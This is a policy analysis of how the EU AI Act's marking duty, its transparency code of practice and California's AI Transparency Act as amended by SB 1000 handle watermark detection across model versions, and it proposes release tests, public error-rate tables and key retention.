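Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their text, image, audio and video output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty applies to whatever the system generates, so lawmakers don't have to update it when a developer releases a new model. However, the provider's methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

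The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The transition period applied to systems rather than individual files, so a developer doesn't have to mark an image that its model made in 2025.

The code, published in June 2026, sets out how a company can meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will monitor signatories mainly by checking whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50(2) and show their compliance another way. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years. ElevenLabs released v3 and v4 15 months apart, so rules that depend on a particular technique could be out of date before a review.

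Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires signatories to test their marking and detection before they put a system on the market, and "regularly thereafter". The tests must reflect real-world use. Testing before release is the code's most direct protection against a detector falling behind a new model, because a developer that tested its detector on the new model's output would discover the failure before customers did. Signatories must also follow up substantiated problems that outsiders report.

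The measure refers to a new system, though, not a new model. ChatGPT remained the same product when OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 with 4o image generation. If a developer treats such a change as an update to an existing system, it might not test the detector until the next regular check, and the code doesn't define "regularly". The new model's output would still need a mark under Article 50(2), but a faulty mark could go unnoticed for longer.

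### Accuracy without a required number

Measure 3.2 requires a high level of reliability. The developer first measures how accurately its detector finds the mark in unaltered content, then how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. The test material should include files that the developer's system did not generate and, as far as possible, none that the developer used in training.

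A company that followed this measure would have to test short and long recordings separately, so it would notice if its detector examined only the first minute. But the list doesn't include model version, so a developer could combine the outputs of all its current models and report one figure for each length. If an older model supplied 90% of the test clips and a new model supplied the rest, a detector that caught 95% of the older model's clips and only 5% of the new model's would still have a combined detection rate of 86%.

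The code requires "low error rates" but gives no number for missed content or false positives. Its glossary defines an error rate as the probability of misclassifying content as AI-generated. Taken literally, that covers only false positives, but the measure also requires detecting the mark accurately, which must also account for misses.

A single minimum detection rate would not suit all content. A rate of 99% may be realistic for a watermarked photograph, but no method reaches it on a 200-token mathematical proof. A minimum low enough for the proof would be far too easy to meet for the photograph. The drafters could have set separate minimums for each type and length of content, but they left developers to use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

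The public may never see the results, because the code doesn't clearly require signatories to publish accuracy figures. Signatories must document how they comply and give that documentation to regulators who make a reasoned request. The code also makes it optional to name the model version in a file's metadata.

### When a developer replaces or withdraws a detector

Under Sub-measure 2.1.4, a signatory may retire a detector only if it provides an alternative with "the same or better detection capabilities". The alternative must also be backward compatible, meaning that it can still detect content the signatory marked earlier. A signatory that introduces a new watermark key must therefore keep the old one and have its detector check for both.

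"The same or better" is hard to apply without a common measure. Suppose the old detector finds 95% of marked texts, while its replacement finds 99% of texts with the new watermark and 85% of those with the old one. If half the texts people check have the old watermark, the replacement finds 92% overall, which is worse. If only a tenth do, it finds 97.6%, which looks better even though it misses three times as many old texts as the old detector. As new content accumulates, a test based on the average becomes easier to pass. Requiring the replacement to match the old detector on old content would avoid this problem.

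If a developer stops offering its own detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, it has to give the detector to the market surveillance authorities. The authorities can still check older content, but journalists and teachers lose direct access. This requirement applies to detectors that the signatory developed itself, so it may help less with a tool like ElevenLabs' Audio Detector, which relies mainly on Google's watermark.

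The backward compatibility rule also protects only marked content. ElevenLabs could retire its old speech classifier without breaking the rule, because the recordings that only the classifier can recognise were never watermarked.

Measure 2.2 makes classifiers optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements. A signatory that offers one may limit its results to verified experts, and must tell users, as far as technically feasible, whether a result came from a watermark, metadata or a classifier. This disclosure would help users of a tool like the Audio Detector, where a positive result from the watermark is stronger evidence than one from the classifier. But the code does not require developers to retrain a classifier when they release a new model.

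### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) became operative on 2 August 2026, after a seven-month delay. It requires developers to provide a free, public tool that lets anyone check whether an image, video or audio recording came from their system. Users must be able to upload a file, enter a link or reach the tool through a programming interface. The act does not cover AI-generated text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

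Developers also have to put a hidden disclosure in the content. It must give the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The original act required the developer's own tool to be able to detect this disclosure, so a developer would break the rule by releasing a new model whose disclosure the existing tool could not read.

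Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares the original act with the amended version. The amendment renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which better describes software that looks for a mark. It also lets developers direct users to another company's tool and removes the option for users to add a visible label. The original act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 extends it to every generative system publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions.

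SB 1000 still ties the disclosure to the detection tool but may weaken that requirement. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must be "compatible" with the tool, and the whole duty to include it applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". In the original, that condition applied to the disclosure's contents and permanence, but not to whether the tool could detect it. A developer whose new model defeats its watermark could therefore more easily argue that marking the output was not feasible. The argument would be weak for most images, since a program like Google's encoder can mark a finished picture from any generator.

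The act sets no error rate, requires no test before release and has no explicit rule on backward compatibility. Developers must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use it in "any attempt" to improve the tool, but the act doesn't require an attempt.

Individuals cannot sue, but state and local authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a year-long gap would cost about $1.8 million. That might matter little to a leading AI company, but it is probably well above the cost of testing a watermark before release.

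California's governor has also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks, according to the governor's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). From January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from content where technically feasible to avoid it.

The European and Californian rules are similar partly because the people who wrote them worked together. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the academics who chaired the work on the EU's marking rules describe them as aligned with California's. A developer can probably meet most of both sets of rules with the same watermark and tool for images, audio and video.

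### The rules applied to the earlier failures

Suppose these rules had already applied when ElevenLabs released v3 and when OpenAI withdrew its 2023 text classifier.

| Rule | Eleven v3 gap | Withdrawal of the 2023 text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Not prevented | Not prevented, because they exclude text |
| Article 50(2) and the EU code | Largely prevented for new recordings | Probably not prevented, but ChatGPT's text would have carried a watermark |
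| California's act | Largely prevented for new recordings | Not prevented, because it excludes text |

The White House commitments would not have helped detect speech from v3 even if ElevenLabs had signed them. ElevenLabs already had a public tool that recognised speech from some of its models, and the promise to mark the output of new systems would have applied only after the company had developed a watermark.

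Under the EU code, ElevenLabs would have had to watermark v3's speech, attach signed metadata to the files and test both before launch. California's act would have required a hidden disclosure that the company's tool could read. The classifier could have remained just as unreliable on v3, but users could have checked for a watermark instead. ElevenLabs began watermarking about two months before both sets of rules took effect, which suggests the deadline influenced its timing.

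Neither set of rules would have helped someone with a v3 recording made before the deadline. They require marks on new output but don't cover retraining a classifier to detect unmarked recordings that people have already downloaded.

DALL·E 3 is a similar case, because OpenAI did not yet watermark images when it replaced the model in 2025. The EU code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, and lists screenshots among the changes that marking should withstand. If OpenAI had followed that rule, a screenshot of a 2025 ChatGPT image would probably still be identifiable today.

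OpenAI's 2023 text classifier would have fallen under the optional part of the EU code. If a signatory includes a classifier in its detection solution, the rule about "the same or better" capabilities might apply to it, but backward compatibility covers only marked content. OpenAI could probably have withdrawn the classifier as long as it kept a detector for its watermark.

That outcome is reasonable, because a rule that forced OpenAI to keep such an inaccurate tool online would have prolonged the harm to wrongly accused students. After July 2023, users lacked a better replacement. Article 50(2) would have required OpenAI to watermark ChatGPT's text, and the company's watermark was reportedly ready by about the time it withdrew the tool.

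### What a version-robust commitment needs

A commitment is version-robust if it still guarantees detection after the developer changes the model. Past failures suggest four requirements for this, and existing rules only partly meet them.

| Requirement | White House commitments | EU code | California's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the new model before release | No | Yes for a new system, unclear for a new model in an existing one | No |
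| Public coverage and error rates by version | No | Accuracy by length and content, not clearly public or by version | Version information in marked files, but no error rates |
| Old keys and detectors kept | No | Yes, for marked content | Not explicitly |
| Sampling by outsiders | No | Optional | Public tool, but no required tests |

The release test should use the same detector and threshold that the public will use. The developer would give the old and new models the same prompts, match the outputs in length, and compare the detection rates. It would also measure false positives on human work and on competitors' output. Without the false-positive check, a developer could pass by lowering the threshold until the tool flagged nearly everything.

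Such a test doesn't have to be large. If a detector finds the mark in all of 300 independent outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of comparable outputs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs to test about 3,000 human-made files and get no false flags.

Text watermarks go undetected too often for a test that allows no misses, so the developer would have to compare the two models' detection rates. With 1,000 texts from each model and a detection rate of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points, so a five-point fall would stand out clearly. A large failure would show in a much smaller sample. If the ElevenLabs classifier caught 80% of older clips but only 10% of v3's, it would flag about 40 of 50 older clips and five of 50 v3 clips.

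The test has to be a condition of release, with a limit set in advance on how far the rate may fall. ElevenLabs published its notice about v3 but kept offering the model without a watermark. If a notice satisfies the commitment, a developer under commercial pressure has little reason to do more.

The results should go into a public table that lists, for each model version and product, the date marking began, the detection rate at several lengths and the false positive rate. Developers already publish some of this information, such as Anthropic's list of supported Claude models and OpenAI's detection rates for its text watermark. An investigator who knew both when marking began and how reliable detection is could work out whether a "not detected" result means anything for a particular file.

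Developers should also keep every watermark key and the software needed to use it, such as the old model's tokenizer. An archive of watermarked samples would let them rerun the same test whenever they change the detector. Under the EU code, a detector goes to the authorities only when the developer stops offering it. Depositing a copy with an independent body at launch would be safer, because a company going bankrupt may not have the staff to arrange a transfer.

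Finally, outsiders should test the detector on their own samples. A developer that chooses its own test material may choose material that is easier to detect than what customers generate. Independent testers could create content through ordinary accounts, so that the company can't treat their output differently, and submit it to the detector. With even 100 clips, they could measure a detection rate of 80% with a standard error of four percentage points.

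The EU code makes such sampling easier without requiring it. Signatories must give independent researchers free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. If asked, they must also provide a signed copy of each result with a timestamp and a hash of the file, so a tester could prove that a detector missed a particular file on a particular day. But the code doesn't require them to include which version of the detector produced the result.

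Regulators may soon have more auditors to choose from. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised framework for AI audits that includes independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia already have such laws. Such organisations could sample detectors if a law or contract gave them that job.

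### Cost

Generating the test material is cheap. A developer with 19 text models would need 51,300 texts to test 300 from each model for every combination of three lengths and three subjects. At 400 tokens each and an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, these would cost about $500, and adding one new model would cost less than $30. Staff time costs much more, because people have to collect human-written texts, investigate failures and maintain old detectors. A failed test could also delay a profitable release.

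These costs are harder for small developers to bear, and SB 1000 now applies to them too. Small developers can reduce the costs by sharing, since both California and the EU let a developer rely on another company's detector, and the EU code also lets it rely on that company's test results. A small company that uses a large developer's model could then publish the large developer's figures, after checking that its own product doesn't remove the mark.

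Privacy rules can make detectors harder to maintain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) quotes TechNet, an industry group, which objected that the bill restricted operational data needed to maintain and improve the tools. The EU code similarly bars signatories from keeping verbatim copies of the files people submit. The objection matters more for classifiers, which could learn from difficult uploads, than for watermark detectors. A developer can still test either kind on content it generates itself.

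### Evasion and forgery

A public table of error rates would also help people avoid detection by showing which model, length or setting the detector misses most often. Anthropic's list already points to such settings for some older Claude models. But anyone with access to a public detector can find its weak points by testing it, which honest users seldom do. Publishing rates by version and length, without the exact settings or edits that defeat the watermark, would give most of the benefit with less risk.

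No release test can guarantee detection after someone deliberately removes a mark, for example by paraphrasing a text with another company's model. Developers can realistically commit to a detection rate for unedited output and to reporting separate rates for common changes such as compression, cropping and light editing.

If someone steals an old key, they can forge its watermark, and a detector that still supports that key will accept the forgeries. Dropping the key would prevent those false positives but would also make older content genuinely marked with it undetectable. A better solution is to keep the key and have the detector report which key it found, with a warning if that key is no longer secure. If someone can show that a file existed before the theft, its watermark would still be good evidence.

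People can also create misleading marks without a key. The California committee describes how someone can feed a real photograph into a generator and get it back almost unchanged but watermarked. The detector then correctly finds the watermark, even though the picture is authentic. SB 1000 requires the disclosure to record whether the system created or altered the content, which helps only if the system can distinguish the two.

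### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are the hardest for any commitment to cover. A watermark like SynthID-Text is not part of the model's weights, so users can run the model without it. Users can also fine-tune the model. The developer may never learn that the new version exists, in which case it can't test that version before release or list it in a table.

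The EU code only encourages developers to build watermarking into the model itself. Developers of open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata. California's rules are stricter as written. From January 2027, a website that hosts models for download may not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required disclosures. But SB 1000 doesn't require developers to monitor licensees, and they have to act only if they know that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules. Someone who downloads a model anonymously and switches off the watermark usually can't be identified.

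Exempting open-weight models altogether would go too far, because their developers often run the same models as a hosted service. They can mark and test that service's output as any other company can. For downloaded copies, they could switch the watermark on by default and publish a classifier trained on the unmarked output. Outsiders could check the classifier thoroughly, since they could generate as many samples from the model as they liked. It might still miss the output of copies that users have fine-tuned.
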